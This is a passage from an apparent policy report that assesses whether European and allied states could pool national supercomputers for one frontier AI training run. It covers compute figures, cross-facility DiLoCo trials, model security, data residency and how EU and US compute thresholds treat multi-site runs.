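The most hopeful comparison for a coalition is with a single company, since American chips belong to competing firms that won't pool them. If five developers equally shared the 19.4 million American chips in RAND's figure, each would have 3.9 million, not much more than the 3.2 million Europe would have if it acted as one developer.

For that to work, European states would need to control nearly all the chips in Europe, and computing power would have to stay split almost equally among American developers. Neither looks likely. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is more than RAND expects for all of Europe two years later.

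Slower growth at the frontier would help more, and there are reasons to expect some slowing. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and developers can't lengthen runs forever. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the new text they could use. And if better algorithms now bring more progress than bigger runs, as McCandlish suggests, developers may choose to use their compute elsewhere. A coalition with all of Europe's chips would keep up if the largest run grew no more than 1.9-fold a year, or 1.5-fold if it had half of them.

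A coalition could also train for longer than 100 days. Doubling the run to 200 days doubles the compute, but at 3.3-fold yearly growth, frontier compute grows 1.4-fold in the extra 100 days. The coalition still gains about 1.4-fold relative to the frontier, so a longer run helps, at least for the first few months.

The sites would have to be large as well as numerous. Nesov projects that the biggest models of 2028 will have 240 trillion parameters. Ordinary training needs 16 bytes per parameter, so each full copy would take 3.8 million gigabytes, while JUPITER's chips have about 2.3 million gigabytes of fast memory. A gigafactory could hold a copy, but none of today's seven public machines could do so without moving much of it to slower memory. Otherwise, they would have to split one copy among them, which would require constant communication, or train a smaller model.

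Methods could matter as much as any of this. If the leading companies' unpublished techniques triple the value of their compute, as Nesov guesses, a coalition without them needs three times as many chips to reach the same quality. That is twice the loss from splitting the run across eight sites, and better networks would not reduce it. The coalition would need researchers who can rediscover those techniques and chips to test them on, so some of the compute counted here toward the final run would have to be set aside for that work.

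## Running one job on machines owned by different states

The calculations in the previous section hold only if machines in several countries can work on one model for months. Researchers have been trying this on public supercomputers since 2023. The training runs that spanned more than one country were small, and the big projects have so far published only plans or results from training at a single site.

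### BOOM and the EuroHPC grants

BOOM has got further than the other big projects. The slides *BOOM* (Ciccone, around the end of 2025) set out a plan to train a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens at three or more European institutions. According to *LLMs pretraining* (Mom, 2025), the team wants to use this run to show, with a small model, that national clusters can train together, and then gather enough compute for a big one.

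EuroHPC gave the team 250,000 H100-hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, to use within three months. The team trained the model on 2.5 trillion tokens in 21 days, using 400 chips. That took about 200,000 of those hours and 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times the compute used for INTELLECT-1. But the run was ordinary training on one machine, which had no internet connection. Ciccone calls it a warm-up and a baseline for judging DiLoCo later.

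The team then began testing DiLoCo. Starting from the copy of the model saved at 1 trillion tokens, it split the batch among several replicas, which it merged every 100 steps. It also tried Streaming DiLoCo and outer gradients of 4 to 8 bits. It planned to do a small proof-of-concept run next, then use clusters in other countries. The team doesn't appear to have published a multi-country run by December 2026. At the speed of the warm-up, the remaining 8.5 trillion tokens would take about 685,000 H100-hours, nearly three times the original grant.

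Two other projects received more computing time but have shown fewer results. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes a grant of 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo, in Italy, for a 27-billion-parameter model, starting in August 2025. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* describes a grant of 800,000 node-hours on LUMI, in Finland, for a 32-billion-parameter model, starting in November 2025. Each grant ran for three months. A node on either machine has four AI chips, so at 30% utilisation the grants would have provided about 8 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each enough to train Covenant-72B.

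Both summaries are project plans, although they end with the claim that the training "proves" federated training to be scalable and secure. Neither project seems to have published a model or any test scores. Each grant covers only one supercomputer, so the projects would have had to find the other machines elsewhere.

### Runs that did cross a border

The University of Turin's xFFL project was an early attempt. In winter 2023 its researchers set out to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on Leonardo, in Italy, and Karolina, in the Czech Republic. Italian text stayed in Italy and Czech text in the Czech Republic. A few months later they ran a lighter kind of training on Leonardo, LUMI and Luxembourg's MeluXina, typically with only four nodes in total. They say on their project page that the method is not ready for production.

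*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented run, which was very small. The run used three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A coordinator program on a single cloud-style virtual machine handed out the training data in blocks and merged the sites' updates.

| | Snellius | LUMI | Frontier |
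|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Netherlands | Finland | United States |
| AI chips | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI250X | AMD MI250X |
| Longest job allowed | 120 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Internet access from compute nodes | direct | outgoing only | web proxy that cuts long connections |
| Round trip to the coordinator | 3 ms | 70 ms | 347 ms |
| Data blocks completed | 215 | 649 | 1,181 |

The model trained across three sites reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site for the same number of steps. A model trained on only Snellius and LUMI reached 37.5, and took almost 20 hours instead of less than 6. The three-site run probably did better than the two-site run partly because Snellius finished it alone, which is much like ordinary training.

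These gaps are surprisingly large. The two-site model's loss was 8.5% higher than the single-site model's, whereas Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 0.2% with two replicas of a model about the same size. But Charles and colleagues tuned the settings for each case and merged every 30 steps, while Palanciyan and colleagues merged every 100 steps and used one learning rate for everything. That rate was too low even for the single-site model, since raising it improved that model's result from 28.2 to 24.5. I would therefore trust this trial more on logistics than on quality. The trial used roughly as much compute as GPT-1 did in 2018, and Palanciyan and colleagues themselves call the value of cross-site training "operational rather than competitive".

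American laboratories have used far more chips, though all under one government. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry problems, using nearly 1,800 Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips in four Department of Energy supercomputers. After eight rounds of about 40 minutes each, the loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the merged model outperformed every site's own version.

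Three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have gone furthest towards routine use. In *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), further training of an 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours across the three labs, including some time in queues, compared with 45 hours on one machine. A perfect three-way split would have taken 15 hours, so the labs lost nearly half the possible speed. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labs have since used the system on classified machines to train models on their own data.

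### What software can work around

Public supercomputers rarely start a large job immediately. Users submit it to a queue, and scheduling software runs it when enough nodes are free. In *FedQueue*, Li, Dey and colleagues (2026) measured typical waits of 8 to 17 minutes for two-node jobs at the four Department of Energy machines. For jobs of 64 nodes or more on Polaris, one of the four, the median wait was over 100 hours. If each site has to queue before every training round, each round takes at least as long as the longest wait.

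FedQueue predicts each site's wait from its recent ones and gives it less work if the wait is long:

training time = length of the round − predicted wait − safety margin

With a 40-minute round, a 17-minute wait and a 2-minute margin, a site trains for 21 minutes. If its update still arrives a round late, the server uses it in the next merge at two-thirds of its normal weight. After almost five hours on the four real machines, the model's loss was 0.37, compared with 0.45 for plain federated averaging. The method helps with waits of minutes but would do little about a wait of 100 hours.

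Palanciyan and colleagues wrote a planner that checks when a job would start on each machine, without submitting the job. In one of their simulated cases, LUMI had a 40-hour queue and Snellius was free. Snellius finished the whole job in 38 hours, before LUMI could join.

Time limits and maintenance are easier to deal with. Any method that tolerates failures lets a site save its work, drop out and later pick up the current model. The University of Turin group points out that a long run on a single machine also has to queue again after each job, so pooling machines doesn't create this problem.

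Software can also balance the work between different chips. When Palanciyan and colleagues gave each site the same amount of work, Snellius finished early and sat idle for 75% of the training phase. Giving it a larger share cut this to 8%. Memory can matter more than the type of chip. On Perlmutter, another of the four American machines, Li, Li and colleagues found that nodes whose chips had 80 gigabytes of memory ran nearly five times as fast as those whose chips had 40, because the chips with less memory had to exchange far more data with each other.

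Frontier's proxy closed the long-lasting connections that the training software normally uses, so the team replaced them with short web requests.

Slow transfers are also partly a software problem. In tests on LUMI, sending a 1.3-gigabyte model to the coordinator and back took about 95 seconds, or roughly 0.24 Gbps. At that speed, exchanging a 1-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would take 37 hours per merge, compared with 80 seconds in the earlier example, which assumed a 100 Gbps link and 4-bit messages. Kotevska and colleagues expect full exchanges to become impractical at that size, as they would be with software this slow.

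### What only the owners can change

Ciccone found that compute nodes generally have no internet access, for security reasons, and that at some centres even the login nodes have none. Ciccone's only remedy is to negotiate with the system administrators and the centre's leadership. An operator could open a single monitored route for model updates, but someone would have to accept the security risk.

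The owners also decide which jobs get priority. To start all four machines together, Li, Li and colleagues reserved 64 nodes on each, which took "extensive advance coordination" with the operators. They don't think this would work routinely. A frontier-scale run would need whole machines for months, and the time limits exist so that other users get a turn. Software can restart a job after 24 hours, but a government or its computing centre has to decide to put the job ahead of other work, such as climate research.

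Smaller rules cause trouble as well:

- Some centres ask for a code from a mobile phone at login, which an automatic system can't provide.
- Not all of them accept another institution's credentials for starting jobs or moving files.
- They charge for time in different units, and some ban the standard software packages that would make their machines behave alike.

Each site must also run code that someone else wrote, next to its own data. Kotevska and colleagues propose that reviewers sign each program and that each site decide whose signatures to trust.

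Most of these obstacles come from borrowing time on machines built for many users. If governments set aside clusters for a pooled run, the queues and time limits would disappear, and the coalition could choose one set of software in advance. Governments could set up a new gigafactory this way from the start, but to do the same with existing machines they would have to turn other users away.

### Every partner gets the model

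Because every DiLoCo site has a full copy of the model, partners don't have to trust anyone to hand over the finished one. But a spy or a dishonest employee could copy the model from any site. If each of eight sites independently has a 2% chance of having the model stolen during a run, the chance of at least one theft is about 15%.

Supercomputer users ordinarily share login nodes, which makes this worse. In the weapons labs' system, the program that exchanges the model runs on these nodes. The labs can restrict who uses them, but a university computing centre serves researchers from many institutions, and keeping out a foreign intelligence service has never been its main purpose.

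Splitting the layers across sites would reduce the risk, but partners would no longer be guaranteed a working copy. Special hardware can hide a program's memory even from the machine's owner, and Kotevska and colleagues recommend it for the most sensitive cases. They also describe a watermarking method that traces a leaked model to the participant it came from, though only after the theft. The method worked almost perfectly with ten participants on a small image-recognition task, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model.

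Even close partners need written rules. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports that executives of the three weapons labs first signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing weights and managing data, even though the labs belong to the same government agency. An agreement between states would also have to cover who may use the model for military purposes, who may sell access to it and what security each site must have.

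### Who runs the merge

The sites' updates have to be combined somewhere, and in the three-supercomputer trial a single virtual machine did this. It was 3 milliseconds from Snellius and therefore probably in or near the Netherlands. Whoever controls such a server can reject a partner's updates, change how much they count or stop the run. They can also see each site's updates separately, which matters if the updates reveal something about secret data.

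States don't have to give one partner this power. In the original DiLoCo, all sites can average their updates directly and apply the same outer step. The weapons labs considered a version in which a randomly chosen site does the merging each round. Carlson explains that the labs used a central server for larger models because merging requires several copies of the model in memory. One copy of their 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes, which is too much for a busy login node, but a dedicated server would have enough memory.

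Decoupled DiLoCo needs its central syncer, but a coalition could split the syncer into parts, as Google does, and place them in different countries, with backups elsewhere, so that no government controlled all of it. The coalition would then need a rule for changing the training settings, because a run can't wait for governments to negotiate when the loss suddenly rises.

The operator may also take on more legal responsibility. AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026) cites research by Woisetschläger and colleagues, who found that under European law the sites and the server operator share responsibility, and that careless designs leave it unclear who is responsible for what. The burden tends to move towards the operator, so a state might want the control that comes with running the server but try to avoid the liability.

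### When a state leaves

The software can handle a site's departure with little disruption. In the three-supercomputer trial, each site leased a few blocks of data at a time, and the lease ran out if the site stopped sending signals. Frontier's first job died while holding nine blocks, so the coordinator gave five to LUMI and the other four to Frontier after it restarted. Sites dropped out four times in 24 hours, but only 25 of the 2,070 blocks handed out had to go back to the pool, and no data was lost or trained on twice.

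The lost computing power matters much more. JUPITER has about 43% of the capacity of the seven public machines in the previous section. If Germany withdrew it halfway through a 100-day run, the other six would need 88 more days to finish, instead of 50. Germany would still have the half-trained model and the machine best able to finish training it.

This gives the largest contributor the most bargaining power and the smallest partners the most reason to stay. A treaty could require members to pay into a common fund in advance, much as Leicht proposes for a single project, but it couldn't stop a government from switching off a cluster on its own soil. The coalition could instead make leaving less attractive, for instance by running the later stages of training at a site its members jointly control. A state that left early would then miss the reinforcement learning that makes a model much more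 useful.

### Can the data stay at home?

DiLoCo exchanges parameters, so training text can remain where it is. The University of Turin group left its Italian and Czech text in place, and the weapons labs do the same with classified documents. *TechDispatch #1/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), presents keeping raw data at its source as a way to reduce privacy risks.

Sharing model updates instead of data still leaves privacy risks. Kotevska and colleagues cite attacks that recover training data from shared updates, or detect whether a particular record was used. Adding noise to the updates makes such attacks harder but can also make the model worse. The finished model may repeat passages it has memorised, and with DiLoCo every partner has a copy. If someone could extract personal data from the parameters, sending the parameters abroad might raise some of the same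 legal questions as sending the data. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele want the EU to clarify the law on this for training within its borders. A coalition with Canada, Japan or India would need answers for several legal systems.

Keeping data at home also makes it harder to recover when a site leaves. Palanciyan and colleagues could reassign blocks easily because all three sites held an identical copy of the dataset. If only Italy holds the Italian text and Italy leaves, no other site can take over its share. The sites' models also diverge when they train on different data. In the chemistry experiment, each supercomputer trained on its own type of problem, and between merges the specialised models did clearly worse on the full range of tasks.

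A sensible compromise would be to copy the public text to every site and keep only medical records, government archives and similar material in their home countries. Most of the training could then continue no matter which state withdrew.

### Conditions on the chips

A coalition that uses American chips must also consider the terms of the chips' export licences. Limits on who may use the chips, or on what may be done with models trained on them, could prevent a cluster from joining a pooled run even if its owner wanted to.

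If the Remote Access Security Act became law and the US government required licences for remote use as well, low-communication training might have an advantage. Each state can start the jobs on its own machines and send only model updates, so no foreigner needs to log in. But in the chemistry experiment, a central server sent jobs to all four supercomputers, which looks much more like remote access. A coalition that expects trouble over licences should prefer the first design, though whether that would avoid the problem depends on how officials wrote and interpreted the rules. The trials described here don't test this, since they used small models that gave officials no reason for concern.

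### EuroHPC already shares machines

Supporters of pooling can argue that European states solved many of these problems years ago. Through EuroHPC's common system of applications and grants, a researcher in one country can get time on a machine in another. OpenEuroLLM (2026) describes a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres that is building language models this way. Thomas van Osch, who also worked on the three-supercomputer trial, trains models for the consortium from Amsterdam, using supercomputers in several countries.

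This is a good reason not to start a new institution. EuroHPC has the accounts and the technical staff, and it is used to dividing scarce machines among states. It could also ask its centres for a common login and an approved route for model updates, which would remove several of the obstacles above at little cost.

EuroHPC shares its machines in small portions. It offered the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for a year, on one or more supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The European Commission has since chosen a consortium called EUROPA, which will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. Using 2.5% of the combined capacity of JUPITER, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo for a year would provide about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly one-ninetieth of the compute probably used to train GPT-6 Astra. For a pooled run, EuroHPC's members would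 have to give one project most of their machines and turn away most of the scientists who now use them.

EUROPA also avoids the hardest questions about control because its model will be open. Nobody needs to steal it, and a partner that leaves can still download it. States that want a model for intelligence work, or as something to bargain with, can't avoid those questions by making it open. EuroHPC offers them a way to share computing time, but they would still have to negotiate who holds the weights and who can stop the run.

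## What pooling does to thresholds set per facility

Governments and analysts often judge AI capacity by the size of single sites. Per-facility thresholds help them assess which states could train a frontier model. When written into law, these thresholds also determine who has to report a cluster or follow extra rules. Pooling lets several smaller sites do the work of one large one, so assessments of a state's capacity need to measure more than the size of each site. A legal threshold applied to each site can also miss a training run that several sites share.

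### The EU's line of 100,000 chips

The European Commission's gigafactory plan sets the clearest threshold. Each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as the largest AI factories, so that it can train frontier models. The Council of the European Union's briefing note for EU governments, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), gives a similar figure as an example and puts the cost of each gigafactory at €3 billion to €5 billion.

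The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) reports that members voted 604 to 37 for a text that defined a gigafactory as a facility with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. Parliament had only an advisory role, and the governments left that number out of the final regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) instead defines a gigafactory by its purpose, as a facility with enough capacity to develop and run very large AI models. Its introduction says frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many top processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The largest factory has 25,000, so that means at least 75,000 to 100,000, and the figure rises as the factories grow.

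Parliament's version would also have counted processors rather than H100-equivalents. A B200 is worth about two H100s, so 100,000 B200s would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

The threshold is already out of date as a test of who can match the largest training runs. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and would need almost a year to match the estimated compute of the GPT-6 Astra run. They could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took, in 39 days. The threshold is therefore still a fair guide to who has enough chips to train a very good model, if their methods are as efficient as Anthropic's.

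The regulation allows pooling. During the negotiations, governments added a provision for gigafactories with several sites, in one or more countries. A single consortium must run all the sites as an "integrated technical entity", very fast networks must connect them, and at least one site must be large enough to be a gigafactory by itself. Five sites with 25,000 H100-equivalents each would not qualify, even though they would total 125,000. The sites must also be in EU member states, so Canada could not host one even after joining EuroHPC.

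The full-size site helps customers who need one big cluster. But the condition means EU law treats smaller sites as additions to a gigafactory, while research on low-communication training suggests they could sometimes replace one.

### How small a site can be

Suppose one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a certain model in a certain time. If n equal sites are to produce an equally good model in the same time, each needs

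size per site = 100,000 × L / n

where L is the extra compute that the run needs because it is split. By Epoch AI's rule, L rises by about 14% each time the number of sites doubles.

| Equal sites | Extra compute (L) | H100-equivalents per site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00× | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1.14× | 57,000 | 114,000 |
| 5 | 1.37× | 27,000 | 137,000 |
| 8 | 1.50× | 19,000 | 150,000 |
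| 15 | 1.70× | 11,000 | 170,000 |

Eight sites, each smaller than the largest AI factories, could do the work of one gigafactory, but they would need 50% more chips in total. The benefit of further splitting shrinks quickly. Going from one site to two cuts the size of each site by 43,000 chips, while going from eight to fifteen cuts it by only 8,000 and adds 20,000 chips to the total.

The rule may underestimate how much compute each site needs when a run has very many sites. Horoi and colleagues' results for a small model with 128 workers imply an L of roughly 20. At that value, each of 128 sites would need about 16,000 H100-equivalents, hardly fewer than with eight sites, so there would be almost no point in splitting the run that far. National clusters would probably do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

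Real sites also differ in size. If four sites have 100,000 H100-equivalents in total, then under the same rule a fifth needs roughly 4,500 to be worth including as a full replica.

Memory sets a separate minimum, because each site has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter and 80 gigabytes per H100,

minimum number of H100s = 16 × parameters / 80 billion

before counting the working space for the text.

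| Parameters | Minimum H100s per site |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 200 |
| 10 trillion | 2,000 |
| 72 trillion (Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design) | 14,400 |
| 240 trillion (Nesov's projection for 2028) | 48,000 |

Every national cluster has enough memory to train a model with a trillion parameters, but no AI factory of the planned size would have enough for the models Nesov expects in 2028 unless it moved much of the data to slower memory. Newer chips hardly change this when clusters are measured in H100-equivalents, because a B200 has a little over twice the memory of an H100 but also counts as about two of them.

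The network connection doesn't get cheaper for small sites either, because an outer gradient is as big as the model whether 5,000 chips produced it or 50,000. Fifteen small sites therefore need three times as many links as five large sites, each just as fast, and fifteen teams to look after them.

If neighbouring states link their clusters with fast fibre and run them as a single replica, the minimum size applies to the group as a whole. A measure for pooled runs therefore has to account for the links between sites as well as the chips at each site.

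Pooling doesn't enable any member to train such a model alone. A state with 27,000 H100-equivalents could be one of five equal partners in a gigafactory-sized run, and Germany's JUPITER is close to that size, at 24,000. None of the other six public supercomputers counted earlier has half as many. Ranking states by their largest site would still show which ones can train a frontier model independently, but not which ones could train one as part of a coalition. It would also be a poor guide to which states will have such a model, because every partner that holds a full replica ends the run with a complete copy.

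### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

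The best example of a per-facility threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It separately required reports on computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, if their machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

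The order combined the two tests in one place, where it told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered a model only if its training needed more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a large cluster in a single data center.

At the H100's 16-bit rate, 10²⁰ operations per second takes 100,000 chips, the same number the Commission gives for a gigafactory. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in 39 days, so the order's thresholds for clusters and models were well matched for a model trained at one site.

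But the order did not specify the precision. At the 8-bit rate, 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold. Sieker quotes a higher rate of 4 quadrillion operations per second, which assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero (sparsity). At that rate, 25,000 H100s would be enough. The same threshold in operations per second can therefore mean very different numbers of chips.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but still did not specify the precision. More importantly for pooled runs, it dropped the words about a single data center. A cluster would be any set of machines "transitively connected" by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. If machine A has such a link to B, and B to C, all three would belong to the same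 cluster even if A and C have no direct link.

This is the closest any of these texts comes to counting connected sites together. The links that Microsoft and other companies are building between their campuses would meet its speed threshold, since they are far faster than 300 gigabits per second. It is less clear whether officials would have treated a cable between two cities as "data center networking".

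In January 2025, the White House revoked the 2023 order that the Commerce Department's proposal was meant to carry out. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a newer order instead encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026.

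### One run on five national sites

Suppose five EU states announce a pooled run. Each provides a site with 25,000 H100s, and a joint body coordinates the training, which lasts 100 days at 30% utilisation. The run uses about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6.5 × 10²⁵ per site. The partners plan to offer the finished model in Europe and the United States. The table applies each way of counting to this run, including the two American ones that are no longer in use or never took effect. It leaves aside whether each rule would apply to foreign governments.

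| Rule | What it counts | Line | The five-site run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | total training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 times the line |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | total training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 times the line |
| 2023 order, clusters | peak speed of one data center | 10²⁰ per second | 0.25 × 10²⁰ at each site |
| 2024 proposal, clusters | peak speed of all machines joined by fast links | 10²⁰ per second | 1.25 × 10²⁰ if the links qualify, otherwise as above |
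| EU gigafactory regulation | size of the largest site | no fixed number | no full-size site |

The speeds in the table are for 16-bit numbers. They double at 8-bit precision, but each site is still below the threshold and the five together are still above it.

The laws that count total compute handle this run without difficulty. The total is also easy to calculate, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the model has 1 trillion parameters and the five sites together process 54 trillion tokens, the total is

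6 × 1 trillion × 54 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A coordinator using Decoupled DiLoCo already collects each site's token count.

These laws are, if anything, slightly stricter on pooled runs, because they count all the operations performed, including the extra ones that splitting the run requires. By Epoch AI's rule, a five-site run using 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model about as good as one trained with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a single site. A coalition would therefore come under the law with a somewhat weaker model than a company training at a single site would.

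Two kinds of work are harder to classify. In an open network such as Covenant-72B's, the organisers discarded some participants' updates, and it is debatable whether the developer "used" the computing behind those updates to train the model. National sites would waste little computing this way. Reinforcement learning could matter more. For INTELLECT-2, outside contributors did most of the computing by running the model to generate answers. California's law includes computing for reinforcement learning, so on a natural reading it counts the computing used to generate those answers. A state that only ran the model and sent back text would then be adding to the total.

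### Who the developer is

Even when the total is clear, a rule still has to specify who is responsible for it. California puts the duties on the "person" who trained the model or initiated its training. In the five-state example, the obvious candidate is the joint body that starts the run. If the partners had only an agreement between their computing centres, the wording would fit less well, because each centre would have trained part of the same model and it would be unclear whether they were one developer or five. The Commerce Department's proposal would have suited such a case better, since its definition of a company included any organised group of persons, such as universities and research centres.

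California's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York first used a test based on compute but switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. California counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million, and an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer or is under common control with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines affiliates the same way.

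Lawmakers wrote this test for companies, and it produces odd results for governments. A joint body that gives its model away may earn almost nothing, while the governments behind it collect hundreds of billions in taxes. It is unclear whether a government can be an affiliate, or whether taxes count as revenue. If either does not qualify, the body would have only the lighter duties that California places on every frontier developer. These include publishing a basic report on the model when deploying it and reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days.

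It is also unclear when the model would count as deployed, which in California means made available to a third party. If the joint body is the developer, giving the model to five governments might count. If the governments are the developers, it probably wouldn't, and the duty would begin when someone else got access.

These state laws depend little on where the chips are. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. None of the five sites is there, so the act would cover the model only once it was available to users in the state or running on machines there.

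The EU's AI Act likewise puts its duties on the provider, which develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A public authority can be a provider. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models for the whole EU, so five member states would not have to agree on which national regulator was in charge. A coalition that included Japan or Canada would still have to agree on who was in charge outside the EU market.

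The American proposal of 2024 applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Five European governments would have had nothing to report, however large their training run. But an American cloud company that owned one of the five sites would have had to report its cluster if it was big enough.

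None of these laws divides responsibility for a model's safety among the states that host its training. The gigafactory regulation deals with the related problem of a gigafactory that spans several countries. Each host is answerable to the EU only for the EU money it receives, and the partners' agreement must set out how they share liability and which technical, operational and regulatory responsibilities each one has.

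A coalition could use that clause in its agreement for a training run, naming one body as the developer and one authority to supervise it, and requiring every site to record the tokens it processed. Arranging this before the run would take almost no effort, but it would be much harder afterwards, when the finished model is in five countries and there may be a safety incident to explain.

### Whether compute thresholds still work

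Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, doubted that compute thresholds would last even before states discussed pooled runs. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Hyperdimensional's essay from autumn 2024, accepts them as a temporary way to get the few largest companies talking to the government. Ball's objections to using them for anything more lasting are that:

- computing gets cheaper, so a fixed line covers more and more small developers
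- if lawmakers raise the line, they miss models that have become just as capable with less compute
- some models improve when they spend longer on each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't capture
- developers can divide training among many data centers, which makes the full size of a run harder for a government to see.

According to Anthropic's account of its 2026 models, some of the world's best models may fall below the threshold that California and New York chose to identify frontier models, which supports the point about efficiency. This problem is unrelated to pooling, and the EU's lower threshold would probably still cover most of these models.

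From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. For the EU, Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Given Anthropic's figures, raising it that far now looks like a mistake.

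Ball's argument about divided training is strongest against rules applied to each facility separately. Ball was cautious about how far such training would go, because in 2024 nobody knew whether developers could split a run between data centers with different owners, how many sites could take part, or whether the chips could be of different types. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since shown that different owners can train a model together, and the trial on three public supercomputers mixed Nvidia and AMD chips. All these runs were far below frontier scale, so Ball's questions are only partly answered.

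The main reply comes from Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, in which researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even when all of a company's sites are counted together. Governments can track what those companies buy. Cloud companies also know which customers rent a lot of computing power, and could tell the authorities. Large data centers and the construction of new fibre links between them are hard to miss.

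The argument about chips is the most convincing. Repeating the Astra run in 100 days would take about 350,000 H100s at one site or, by Epoch AI's rule, about 520,000 across eight sites. Splitting the run therefore increases the number of chips that someone has to make, sell and deliver. National clusters also leave a paper trail of budgets, tenders and export licences. Fibre is a weaker sign than it was, because Google's 12-billion-parameter run used ordinary connections. Transformer also warns that this may change as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training.

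In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion about what to count. They recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, with data centers as a secondary check, mainly because very few companies make the chips and many data centers can act as one. An agreement to limit large training runs might therefore need inspectors at fairly small sites too. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible, but only if the countries involved are willing to let inspectors in.

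Checking what the chips are doing is much harder than counting them. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to verify them. Electricity meters can show that a site is busy, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and many public supercomputers do both. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

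An openly pooled run has an advantage over a company's run because each of the five states sees the merged model at every synchronization and has a reason to check that the others are doing their share. If one site claimed far more tokens than its chips could process, its partners could notice. The five governments could all agree to understate the total to outsiders, but each would then have to keep the secret.

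Kryś and colleagues are more worried than Transformer about whether governments can keep up. They think customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly for rules based on training compute. They still expect export controls to work, and suggest these could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment that joins chips within a machine. This makes sense for pooled runs because each site still needs fast chips with fast connections between them.

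Kryś and colleagues also ask who could stop a dangerous training run. A network with no central coordinator may have nobody to give the order. A pooled run would have a coordinator, but another partner could continue training from its own copy of the model even if one government switched off its cluster and persuaded the coordinator to stop merging. A law that requires a developer to be able to halt training would therefore work only if all five states had agreed in advance to obey the same order.
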